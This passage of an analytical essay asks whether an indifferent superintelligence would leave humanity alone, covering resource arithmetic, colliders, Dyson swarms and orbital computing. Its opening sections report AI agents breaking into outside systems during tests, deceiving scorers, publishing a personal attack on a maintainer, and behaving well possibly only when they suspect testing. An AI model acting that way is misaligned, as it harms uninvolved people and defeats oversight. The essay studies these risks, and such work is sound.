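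The same gap between answers and actions appeared in six of the seven models in this comparison, including Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 and two from OpenAI. The exception was the newer Claude Opus 5.5, which did not attack in any of the replays. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect this is partly because it more often recognised that it might be in a test. The replays can't show whether Opus 5.5 is more considerate or behaves well mainly when it suspects that someone is checking. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to mean much. They also built 100 other simulated scenarios and found that models besides Mythos 5 attacked uninvolved parties there too.

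These results also weaken Thorstad's argument from GPT-4o's refusal to infect people with tumours. Mythos 5 gave similarly reassuring answers about the maintainer but attacked anyway. Concern that a model expresses in conversation belongs under *G* only if it also affects what the model does halfway through a difficult task.

### How much these cases count for

The agents that reached outsiders had no interest in them, so indifference alone does not keep an AI out of other people's affairs. It is less clear how often agents behave this way, or whether a superintelligence would.

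Such incidents seem to be rare across everything models do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Each time, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. However, it selected only 9.2 million of these for closer review, based on a first scan for signs of internet access. In most of the others, the model probably had little opportunity to reach anyone, so they are weak evidence of whether it would hold back when it had the chance. By contrast, every agent in AISI's test had internet access, and Mythos 5 overstepped in about a fifth of its runs.

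A better reason for caution is that people had asked the agents in all these tests to break into something, and an agent already looking for weaknesses in one computer system may easily move on to another. An AI that studied distant galaxies would not start out looking for weaknesses. But agents with more ordinary work can also act against people who get in their way. Anthropic (2026) cites a case outside testing in which a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to get the decision reversed.

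Many of the tasks were also impossible or seemed to be. Some of the Hugging Face attackers had exhausted the permitted approaches, and a mistake in AISI's instructions led Mythos 5 to conclude in several runs that it had to exceed the intended limits to succeed. An AI with a feasible goal and plenty of equipment would have less reason to exceed its limits. But AISI found that the mistake did not fully explain the behaviour, because Mythos 5 also overstepped in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly.

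People had set the standard of success for the Hugging Face agents, which gave the agents another unusual reason to take an interest in outsiders. An agent that expects a scorer to judge its work can gain by learning about the scorer or deceiving it. An AI that only wanted an accurate map of Andromeda would have no scorer to deceive, and a forged map would not help it. But it would still need data, computers and electricity, and might look for them on other people's systems.

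None of these agents was superintelligent. A more capable agent might have realised that the flags it already had would earn full marks, or found a legitimate way to solve AISI's challenge. It might then have had no use for Hugging Face or the maintainer and left them alone. But it would also have been better at getting what it wanted from them. A careful human stopped Mythos 5's code from entering the project. Most of the Hugging Face attackers stopped when their runs ended, apparently because something outside the group shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest.

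The agents' goals also came from a prompt and lasted only hours or days. The "DO NOT ATTACK" replays suggest that an instruction could often override the methods an agent had chosen, but an AI with a settled goal of its own might ignore such an instruction. On the other hand, it might have far more time. The agents in these tests had limited budgets, so finishing at all could depend on taking a shortcut through someone else's property. For an AI that expects to work for centuries, going around people might delay the work by only a tiny fraction, which would make *L* smaller. Whether *L* would be small enough depends on what the work requires and how much the AI loses by waiting.

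## How much would research in physics or mathematics disturb the rest of the world?

An AI that cares only about mathematics can do its research with just computers and electricity. If it cares about physics, it will eventually have to test its theories with experiments, which also need materials and space. The most ambitious experiments would need far more energy than people have ever used.

### The Riemann hypothesis

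The best-known example of runaway thinking involves the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. The answer helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. In the thought experiment, people ask an AI to prove the hypothesis, and it kills everyone by turning all the matter in the solar system, including Earth, into computers. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* tentatively traces the idea to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

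On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Finding the proof did not require the resources of a whole planet. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that it consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*).

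Retraction Watch reported in October that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that month, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

These results show that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis did not need a planet's worth of computing. They don't test Minsky's idea, which is about an agent that decides for itself how much computing to use. Anthropic and OpenAI supplied the computers, chose the problems and could stop the work at any time. When OpenAI's model made no progress on a problem, the company could move on to the next one.

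Minsky's machine has not yet found its proof, so an earlier failure is closer to his case than the eventual success. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that a staff member had asked Claude to try seriously to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude did not prove it, but improved a known lower bound on the fraction of the zeta function's zeros that obey the hypothesis. Claude could not have responded to the failure by building more data centres. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are closer to a test of Minsky's case, since they could reach other people's computers and used them, but their goals lasted only as long as their runs.

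Minsky's machine might not stop after finding a proof either, because further checking could make it more certain that the proof was correct. Alpöge's proof could still be wrong if all the programs that checked it had unnoticed bugs. Even if the chance of that were one in a billion, checking with more computers could reduce it slightly.

### The electricity bill for thinking

Data centres used 447 terawatt-hours (447 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, and IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026) reports a forecast of 565 terawatt-hours for 2026. The International Energy Agency expects that consumption could double by 2030 and strain power grids, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030* (2026). These figures cover all data centres, including those used for photo storage and banking.

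On a planetary scale, 565 terawatt-hours a year is not much electricity. Solar panels that convert a fifth of the sunlight reaching them could supply it from about 2,800 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Luxembourg. An AI that needed no more computing than the whole world has now could put its panels in a desert, and few people would notice.

It might not stop there, however. If consumption kept growing at 26% a year, it would double roughly every three years, and the panels would cover all the land on Earth in less than fifty years. People's data centres are unlikely to grow like that for so long because they need customers, but an AI that builds computers for its own use doesn't need any. It could use fusion power instead of sunlight, but then its waste heat could become a problem for everyone else.

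How much an AI would gain by covering the planet depends on the kind of problem it works on. All the land on Earth would give it about 53,000 times the electricity that data centres use today, so it could test about 53,000 times as many separate conjectures. But some problems require trying every combination of a set of yes-or-no choices, and each extra choice doubles the work. An AI that could handle 100 choices with today's data centres could handle only 115 with the whole planet's land, because 2¹⁵ is about 33,000 and 2¹⁶ is more than 53,000.

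An AI that mostly faced searches of this kind would have a small *L*, and a fairly modest amount of trouble with people could outweigh it. This holds only if the AI can expect some trouble and is not in a hurry, because the quickest way to get more computing is to take over existing data centres. That would use no extra land or power, but hospitals and banks would lose the computers they run on.

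### A collider larger than the Sun

Experiments can be much more demanding. Physicists want to know how gravity fits with quantum mechanics, and the natural place to look is at the Planck energy, about 10²⁸ electronvolts per particle. That is around a thousand trillion times the energy of a collision at the Large Hadron Collider. In *SETI at Planck Energy*, Lacki (2015) calculated what a machine that reached this energy would require, to work out how astronomers might detect aliens who had built one.

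The machine would have to be large because electric fields have a maximum strength, above which empty space produces pairs of particles that weaken the field. A straight accelerator would therefore have to be at least 9 million kilometres long, more than ten times the radius of the Sun. Atoms deform in far weaker fields, so a collider built from ordinary matter would have to be several thousand times as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun.

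It would also need a great deal of energy, because hardly any of the collisions would be interesting. Lacki gives the minimum as

Energy ≥ *N* × *κ* × *E* × (*σ*ₐₙᵧ / *σ*ₙₐₜ)

where *N* is the number of interesting collisions wanted, *E* is the energy of each particle and *κ* is the fraction of that energy lost in a typical collision. The last term compares how likely the particles are to collide in any way at all with how likely they are to collide in the way that reveals something new. For protons, it is about 10⁴¹. A single interesting collision would take some 10⁴⁹ joules, or about 70 times as much energy as converting the Sun's entire mass would release.

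Neutrinos rarely collide with each other, so a neutrino collider would waste much less energy. It would need about 4 × 10³⁸ joules, which is the energy the Sun gives off as light in roughly 30,000 years. These figures are the minimum for one collision, and a careful physicist might want thousands of collisions.

If the proton collider did its work over a million years, it would give off as much energy as a billion Suns during that time. If this energy spread evenly in all directions, the collider would have to be more than half a light-year away to heat Earth less than the Sun does. Even at the distance of the nearest star, it would add more than 1% to the energy Earth receives, enough to warm the climate noticeably. If an AI spread the work over 14 billion years instead, the collider would be only as bright as 70,000 Suns. The neutrino version would disturb Earth much less. Over a million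 years, it would need about 3% of the Sun's output for each interesting collision, and an AI could collect that without blocking the light that reaches Earth, if it had a reason to avoid doing so.

Nobody knows whether such a machine is possible. It would hold so much energy that it would be close to collapsing into a black hole, although Lacki found no law of physics that clearly rules it out. An AI might not want one anyway, because much of physics needs only telescopes, modest laboratories and a lot of thought, and a sensible researcher would try these first. But if no new physics appears between the energies people can reach now and the Planck energy, there may be no smaller experiment that settles the question.

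Lacki proposes curiosity as a reason why aliens might rebuild stars or galaxies, though people who expect an AI to withdraw into physics tend to think of curiosity as harmless. Searches for very energetic neutrinos suggest that no bright Planck collider is running in our galaxy now. This might be because curious civilisations find gentler ways to do physics, or because there are no such civilisations nearby.

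### Experiments that could go wrong

A large experiment could also do harm by accident. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) lists three disasters that people have feared from particle colliders. A collider might make a black hole that destroyed Earth, make a particle of "strange matter" that converted the rest of the planet into strange matter, or set off vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a strong enough disturbance could push a small region into a lower state, and that region would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

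Physicists' main reassurance is that cosmic rays have been colliding with the Moon and other bodies for billions of years without causing any of this. Earth's survival is not enough evidence on its own, because nobody would be here to observe the alternative. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* avoids this problem by using Earth's formation date. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster had time to reach them. Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such natural disasters happen less than once in a billion years. Nature produces the relevant collisions at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do, so the risk from accelerators is at most one in a trillion per year.

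This argument applies only to collisions that nature also produces. The most energetic cosmic rays on record have less than a millionth of the Planck energy, and Lacki thinks nature is unlikely to produce Planck accelerators. The one-in-a-trillion figure therefore doesn't apply to an AI's Planck collider.

A collider might not need to reach the Planck energy to be dangerous. In *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, Strumia (2023) writes that current theory suggests the vacuum becomes unstable at an energy scale about a billion times lower. Triggering its decay would take around a thousand overlapping Higgs bosons, the particles associated with mass. Ordinary collisions almost never produce that arrangement at any energy, so cosmic rays are safe. But Strumia speculates that a futuristic collider could produce it on purpose, and that its builders might control the resulting bubble of decayed vacuum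 and extract energy from it. An AI that wanted a lot of energy would then have a motive to try.

Experts disagree about whether the vacuum could decay and whether technology could trigger it. Stone, Saleh and colleagues surveyed 105 researchers for *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), and 20 responded. On whether the vacuum could decay at all, seven gave probabilities of 10% or less, seven gave 70% or more, and six chose 50%, often because they thought nobody could know. Respondents then assumed that it could decay and estimated the chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger this. Eleven put the chance at zero, several of them because they thought the hot early universe would already have done it. Five put it at 90% or more, reasoning that a sufficiently advanced civilisation can do anything physics allows. Some researchers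 refused to take part because they worried that the press would use the results to attack existing colliders, so the sample may not be representative.

Vacuum decay would destroy the AI along with everyone else, which gives even an indifferent AI a reason to be careful. The other two disasters might destroy only the planet where they began. If an AI had moved its own machines to a safe distance, self-preservation would give it no reason to check that Earth was safe too.

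### Staking everything on unknown physics

Some AIs might not be careful even about their own survival. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon considers an AI that wants as many copies of a particular genome as possible, up to some maximum. If the maximum is small enough to fit in a trillionth of the universe, the AI prefers getting that trillionth for certain to a 10% chance of getting the whole universe. If the maximum would fill roughly the whole universe, the AI prefers the gamble.

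Suppose an AI wants to make as many copies of a genome as it can, up to a maximum far beyond what the known universe could hold. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 10²⁰ chance that physics contains some loophole, such as a wormhole to vast new resources, that would allow 10²⁰⁰ copies. On average, looking for it would yield 10²⁰⁰ ÷ 10²⁰, or 10¹⁸⁰ copies. If the known universe has room for only 10¹⁰⁰, the AI does best to put everything into physics experiments instead of filling the universe with genomes. It would look very much like an AI that had lost interest in ordinary affairs for the sake of advanced physics, although its final goal would still be to make copies of the genome.

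Salamon expects such an AI to be fairly cautious about grabbing territory, because its ability to do experiments does not grow in proportion to how much of the universe it holds. Suppose an AI with a trillionth of the universe had half as good a chance of finding the loophole as an AI with all of it. On a scale where the whole universe is worth 1, a guaranteed trillionth would be worth 0.5 and a 10% chance of the whole universe only 0.1, so the AI would take the trillionth. If its chance of finding the loophole grew in proportion to its territory, the guaranteed trillionth would be worth only a trillionth, and the AI would gamble on getting the whole universe.

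This is one of the better reasons to think that an AI with an enormous goal might accept a modest share, and it could also make the AI willing to bargain. But Lacki's figures complicate it, because a Planck collision requires a minimum amount of energy, and an AI with half that amount can't produce one. More territory could enable an AI below that threshold to run the experiment, though it might add very little once the AI is well above it. An AI confined to one planet's resources would be below the threshold unless it could wait an extremely long time.

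The argument also applies only to gambles over territory, and the same AI could be reckless in its experiments. If nearly all the value it expects depends on finding a loophole, the universe it could lose would be worth almost nothing to it by comparison. It would therefore accept a considerable risk of vacuum decay to improve its chances of finding a loophole, and people would be exposed to that risk without sharing in the benefits.

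### Discoveries that reach people

Research can also affect people through its results. In October 2026, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption that much of theoretical computer science had relied on. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* variables can be set to true or false in a way that satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. According to the hypothesis, any method that always works must take a time that grows exponentially with *n*. OpenAI announced a faster method on 26 October. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another, which an internal Claude model discovered. The title means that the exponent in the running time grows more slowly than *n*.

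Computer scientists had used the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard, and those results have now lost their support, but nothing changed for anyone else. Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions. No computer could store a problem that size, so the method is no faster than exhaustive search on any problem that an AI or anyone else could write down.

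A practical, fast enough method for solving 3-SAT would break much of the encryption that protects banks and private messages, because finding the secret key to an encrypted message can be written as a 3-SAT problem. OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves to publish their results. An AI that was indifferent to people would have no reason to publish a discovery like that, but also no reason to hide it or warn anyone. It might leave the method in a file that people could still read. Even an AI that took nothing from people could disrupt their lives in this way, though this is no reason to expect harm from most research, which is of little use to anyone.

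### When a discovery changes the goal

A discovery in physics could also affect the AI's own goals, because those goals are defined in terms of its model of the world, or ontology. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) gives the example of an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it then switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and its goal would no longer have a definite meaning. The agent would have to translate the goal into the new model's terms before it could make plans again.

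De Blanc proposed a method for doing this. The agent tries to match each state in the new model with states in the old one, so that both models predict roughly the same observations and results from each action. It then values each new state according to the old states that match it. In a test, the agent wanted to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believed had four positions, and then learned that there were five. The program matched the new right-hand end with the old one, so the agent still wanted to stand there. The new middle position matched each of the two old middle positions about equally well.

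This is the sensible answer, but the corridor is an easy case. Even there, the program settled on several matches depending on where its search began, and de Blanc reported the best of ten attempts. He described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. A superintelligence might do much better. People also do reasonably well at keeping their goals when their understanding of the world changes. For example, they still wanted warm houses after learning that heat is the motion of molecules.

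An AI devoted to physics is at unusual risk of having its goals change meaning, because its work is to replace its own model of the world. Suppose it leaves Earth alone because it cares about living people for their own sake. That concern would protect them only as long as "living" and "people" kept referring to the same things after each fundamental change in its physics. If it left Earth alone out of fear or because Earth was useless to it, its restraint would not depend on those concepts, but its main goal could still change into one that did need Earth.

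In a 2026 comment on how many people an AI takeover would kill, John Clark Levin suggested that an AI might run a high-energy physics experiment whose results caused it an ontological crisis. The shock might then drive it to kill everyone deliberately, even if doing so badly harmed its own interests. He gave this as an example of irrational behaviour, which he expects from future AIs because today's models often seem to defy people after slipping into a delusional or malicious persona.

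Nothing in de Blanc's account makes that outcome likely. A crisis leaves an agent unsure what its goal means, and hatred of people is only one of many possible results. A new goal that has nothing to do with people is much easier to imagine. People's safety would then depend, again, on whether the AI had a use for what they own.

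## With so much available in space, would Earth be worth taking?

Nearly all the energy in the solar system misses Earth. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts in all directions. By the time this light reaches Earth's distance *d*, it has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *r*, blocks a disc of area π*r*², so the share it catches is:

π*r*² / 4π*d*² = (*r* / 2*d*)² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m / 3.0 × 10¹¹ m)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

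Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. People who expect a superintelligence to leave Earth alone often argue that it would not bother to fight over so little when it could have the rest.

### A treeline for machines

Machines also have less reason than people to be on Earth. They don't need air or food, and clouds and night interrupt solar power on the ground. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that a solar panel in the right orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on Earth.

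A computer in space can cool down only by radiating heat, because there is no air to carry the heat away, so the cold of space helps less than one might expect. In Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026), Ariel Ekblaw, co-founder of Rendezvous Robotics, compares orbiting servers to "little volcanoes". Forethought is more optimistic and estimates that radiators would make up 2 to 5% of the cost of an orbital data centre, but this assumes lightweight radiators that nobody has yet used on that scale.

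Over the long run, heat is a reason for an AI to leave Earth. Almost all the energy it uses ends up as heat, and a planet can lose only so much heat without warming up. In space, the AI can keep adding radiators. Earth also has little fuel compared with what is available in space. Drescher (2026) calculates in *Welfare Biology and AI* that fusing all the deuterium in the oceans would release about as much energy as the Sun does in half a day.

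The Italian chemist Ugo Bardi gives an ecological version of the argument in *The Limits to AIs*, which he wrote with Anthropic's model Claude. He starts with a 1934 experiment in which the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in a flask with the same food, and one of them died out. Two species that depend on the same limited resource cannot share it forever. People need land for crops and AIs would need it for solar panels, and Bardi expects the AIs to win any direct contest. In the extreme case, they would cover the whole planet with panels, leaving nothing alive.

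But species can share a resource if they use it in different places. Trees shade out grass on the lower slopes of a mountain, but above the treeline it is too cold for trees, and the grass gets the sunlight. Bardi expects people and AIs to separate in a similar way. Solar panels do poorly in wet forests, under monsoon clouds and at high latitudes, and he estimates that 30 to 40% of ice-free land is bad for panels but decent for people. Because the minerals for making panels are limited, AIs would put panels where sunlight is strongest, first in deserts and then in space. They could get more minerals from the Moon, Mars and the asteroids, and the competition for land would then be temporary.

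This account is convincing about where AIs would go first, but less so about where they would stop. A tree above the treeline can't make enough food to live, whereas a solar panel in Scotland still produces far more energy than it took to make, even though it does worse than one in orbit. The panel in Scotland becomes worth building once the AI has filled the better sites or has panels to spare, so the AI would leave such places alone only while panels were scarce.

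The AIs in Bardi's future would not fully withdraw from Earth either. They might keep some land near the equator, and they would mine the remaining minerals. A smaller human population would live in the temperate and polar regions, with few minerals and simpler technology. Bardi regards this as peaceful coexistence, but human society would not carry on as before.

### Taking Mercury apart

How long panels stay scarce depends on how fast an AI could build in space. Collecting most of the Sun's light would take a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors around the Sun. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a study of why no aliens seem to have reached Earth, estimated how quickly a civilisation could build one.

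Their plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine the planet and launch the material into orbit, where it becomes mirrors that concentrate sunlight. These collectors beam energy back to Mercury to speed up the next round of mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that each round takes five years, that the collectors deliver a third of the light as useful energy, and that a tenth of this energy is used to lift material. Half of Mercury becomes mirrors. Because the growth is exponential, the machines take the whole planet apart in 31 years and do most of the work in the last four.

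Six hours of sunlight would then be enough to launch probes towards every galaxy they could reach, if each probe delivered a self-copying machine weighing 30 grams. If the machine weighed 500 tonnes, the launches could require up to 11,400 years of sunlight.

The schedule for dismantling Mercury may be too fast because the work could overheat the planet. Lifting most of Mercury in four years takes about 1.4 × 10²² watts. If waste heat equal to even a tenth of that power entered the ground, the surface would reach more than 4,000 K, hot enough to boil iron. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the problem of cooling the planet's core but do not solve it. However, a swarm might need far less material than they allowed. Drescher estimates that mirrors a thousandth of a millimetre thick, with supports, would use about 10²¹ kilograms, or 0.3% of Mercury's mass.

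If the plan did work as described, dimming sunlight would give people on Earth little warning. According to Drescher, sunlight would hardly change for the first 27 years, fall by a few per cent in the next year, and mostly disappear in the final two or three years.

### Leaving a gap for Earth

An AI could leave a gap in the swarm so that sunlight still reached Earth. In reply to the argument from abundance, Yudkowsky compares asking for this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with a fortune of about $170 billion, for $77. The $77 is the same share of his money as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't give him a reason to hand it over, though he might spend $77 on something he wanted. Similarly, losing so little sunlight wouldn't give an AI a reason to spare Earth, but it might do so if it cared about something there.

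The price could also be much higher than $77, because the gap has to stay between Earth and the Sun. Collectors at Mercury's distance go round the Sun in 88 days, while Earth takes a year, so a hole that moved with the collectors would soon face somewhere else. If the collectors can't steer, the only gap that always faces Earth is a ring all the way round the Sun, in the plane of Earth's orbit. A narrow band around a sphere covers a share of it equal to half the band's width divided by the sphere's radius. For a band as wide as Earth looks from the Sun, this is:

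*r* / *d* = 6.4 × 10⁶ m / 1.5 × 10¹¹ m ≈ 4.3 × 10⁻⁵

The ring is about 94,000 times as large as the hole, so the equivalent request to Arnault would rise from $77 to about $7 million. Drescher points out that the AI could avoid most of this loss by fitting every collector with sensors and thrusters to move it aside whenever it was about to shade Earth. But that would add mass and construction time, and Earth would gradually go dark unless the AI constantly maintained the system.

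Keeping a ring empty would also be hard. The plane of any orbit around the Sun passes through the Sun, so a collector on a tilted orbit crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice on every circuit. A swarm needs many tilted orbits to catch light going in all directions, and Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) notes that only a limited number of belts of collectors can fit without crossing. The collectors could turn edge-on each time they crossed the ring, or they could hover on the pressure of sunlight instead of orbiting. To hover, they would have to weigh less than about 1.5 grams per square metre, while Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors weigh 3.9 kilograms per square metre.

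These figures for the hole and the ring treat the Sun as a point, but it is more than a hundred times as wide as Earth. Through a ring of the width given above, at Mercury's distance, people would see only a thin strip of the Sun and get less than 1% of their usual light. To see all of it, they would need a much larger gap:

| Gap in the swarm | Share of the sphere if the Sun were a point | Share needed at Mercury's distance to show the whole Sun |
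|---|---|---|
| A hole that follows Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A ring around the Sun | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 × 10⁻³ |

Most of the light that came through the larger gap would miss Earth, and other collectors further out could catch it. The AI would still have to lose only the one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light that lands on Earth, but keeping the loss that low would take a more complicated swarm.

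To leave Earth as it is, the AI would also have to aim the swarm's radiators away from the planet. A collector that uses sunlight gives off nearly all the energy again as infrared radiation. If the swarm radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would receive its normal sunlight through the gap plus about as much energy again as infrared, and it would warm by roughly 50 K.

### Taking both, and the cost of waiting

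In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) repeats the regions model's point that an AI can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, and adds that speed is valuable. Burning the biosphere might let an AI design and launch its probes a little sooner, so they would reach some galaxies that would otherwise have moved out of range.

Earth also contains about half the matter in the four inner planets, so an AI that ran short of solid material before it ran short of light would find Earth far more valuable than its share of the sunlight suggests. Taking Earth apart would use at least a week of the Sun's entire output, which is a lot at first but not much once the AI has finished its swarm. The AI could get more from the giant planets, but much of their heavier material lies under deep layers of gas.

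Armstrong and Sandberg's figures can be used to estimate how much an AI would lose by delaying its expansion into space. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so distant galaxies keep passing beyond the reach of any probe. For probes that leave now at 99% of the speed of light, the limit is about 13 billion light-years away, and about four billion bright galaxies lie within it. The limit moves closer by at most about one light-year per year. An AI that waited a year would therefore lose about two parts in ten billion of everything it could reach, or roughly one galaxy.

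The gap in the swarm would hardly matter in itself to an AI with ambitions on this scale. If the galaxies within reach are like the Milky Way, the Sun is one of about 10²¹ stars available to it. Almost all of *L*, the AI's loss from leaving people alone, would come from starting later. An AI that never meant to leave the solar system would lose little from a delay, but the sunlight lost through the gap would matter to it for billions of years.

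In a comment on Soares's essay, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guessed that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people. He thought keeping Earth habitable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year, although he noted that people who expect much faster progress might say hours or days. He thought pollution and heat from rapid industrial growth were a more plausible danger than a Dyson swarm, and that the biosphere held too little energy to matter.

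A month's delay loses about two parts in a hundred billion, which is within his range. That is also about a twelfth of a galaxy, or billions of stars. Whether the loss matters to an AI depends on what the AI weighs it against. Christiano thinks *L* is so small that even a very slight concern for people would outweigh it, and he expects many possible AIs to have some such concern. Soares was writing about an AI with no concern for people at all, for which a twelfth of a galaxy is reason enough to avoid the delay. They disagree mainly about how likely an AI is to care a little, and much less about the arithmetic.

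Christiano's estimate is for human survival, which would take fewer resources than withdrawal. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone alive. He notes that this is a tiny fraction even of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI could supply this much power to people in sealed shelters while it used the rest of the planet. It would give up more by leaving them their farms, oceans, mines and power stations, especially early on.

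### While the AI's industry is still on Earth

An AI that already had factories on Mercury could ignore Earth and lose little, but a new AI would not have any. At first, every chip factory, power station and launch site it could use would be on Earth, and people would own nearly all of them. Leaving people alone would then mean giving up close to 100% of the resources it could use.

Exponential growth makes this less decisive than it looks. Suppose the AI's industry doubles every year, and the AI settles for a thousandth of the industrial capacity that it could seize. It starts ten doublings behind, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000, and it reaches every later stage ten years late. More generally, if it starts with a fraction *f* of what it could take, and its industry doubles in time *T*, then:

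delay = *T* × log₂(1/*f*)

With a doubling time of a month, the same restraint would delay it by only ten months. Even a ten-year delay would shrink the universe it could reach by only about two parts in a billion. So a patient AI with nothing to fear would lose very little by starting small. But Christiano mentions that AIs could value the near future much more than the distant future, and an AI that had to keep ahead of a rival could lose a great deal in a few days.

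Growth on Earth would also be dangerous for people even if the AI paid for everything it used. People currently use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, which is what remains after it reflects 30% of the light it catches, and it radiates the same amount back into space. The heat that a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Seen from space, Earth radiates like an object at 255 K, so if extra heat equal to a fraction *x* of the absorbed sunlight is added, the new temperature is:

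*T* = 255 K × (1 + *x*)^¼

After six doublings, energy use would be 64 times today's level, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ watts. That is about 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, and it would warm the planet by around 0.6 K. After twelve doublings, energy use would be about 8 × 10¹⁶ watts, or two thirds of the absorbed sunlight, and would warm the planet by around 35 K. Neither warming figure includes feedbacks, such as extra water vapour in the air, which would probably increase the warming.

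The first six doublings would therefore warm the climate less than people already have, but the next six would make most of the planet uninhabitable. If the AI's industry doubled every year, those next six would take six years, and people might not agree in time that there was a problem. The AI would have no need to notice the heat, since machines can work at temperatures that would kill people and crops.

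This arithmetic applies to energy from nuclear fuel, fossil fuel or satellites that beam power down. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. But they take up land, and panels that convert a fifth of the sunlight would have to cover roughly a quarter of all land to supply 1.3 × 10¹⁵ watts.

To avoid doing this damage, an AI would have to stop expanding on Earth after six or seven doublings and grow elsewhere. If it already had a working base on the Moon or Mercury by then, it might lose only a few doubling times. Otherwise, it would have to hold back its industry on Earth while it built one, just when that industry was most useful. Sparing people would set the AI back most at this point, and an indifferent AI would have no reason to accept the delay.

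### Data centres in orbit

Companies have started to move a little computing into space. Google launched a prototype satellite with four of its AI chips on 1 October 2026 to test how well they withstand launch, radiation and extreme temperatures, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*. Nvidia followed in December with a version of its latest AI computing platform redesigned for space with SpaceX, according to Jewett (2026) in *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*. A group of twelve Chinese satellites has already run a language model in orbit.

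SpaceX has by far the largest plan. On 25 November, the US Federal Communications Commission gave it permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. Neenan (2026), in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*, reports that SpaceX must have the first one in orbit by November 2033 and the last by November 2040. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, reports that the satellites would be 70 to 75 metres in size and orbit 500 to 1,002 kilometres up.

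Whether computing moves to orbit depends mostly on the price of launches, which Forethought put at about $1,500 per kilogram in May 2026. It calculated that if launches cost about $250 per kilogram, solar power in orbit would cost the same as off-grid solar power on the ground, and that at about $100, a whole orbital data centre would cost the same as one on the ground. SpaceX could reach $100 if it flew each Starship rocket about ten times. Forethought doubts that orbit will hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030, but thinks much or even most new capacity could go there during the 2030s. These forecasts assume that AI does not transform the economy first.

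If they are right, a future superintelligence might find much of its computing already in space, with its own power supply and nobody living nearby. That would remove one early reason to compete with people for land and electricity. But broken chips are hard to replace in orbit, and Forethought's model assumes that an orbital data centre loses about 9% of its computing power each year. At that rate, an AI that moved into such satellites and cut its ties with Earth would lose half its computing power in a little over seven years. Until it could mine materials and make chips somewhere else, it would need factories and launch sites that belong to people.

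## Could an AI have enough, or make itself content?

A goal is satiable if a finite amount of resources can fully meet it. An AI with such a goal might stop growing long before it needed anything that people use. If the output of one power station were enough, for example, the AI would also lose nothing as distant galaxies slowly moved out of reach.

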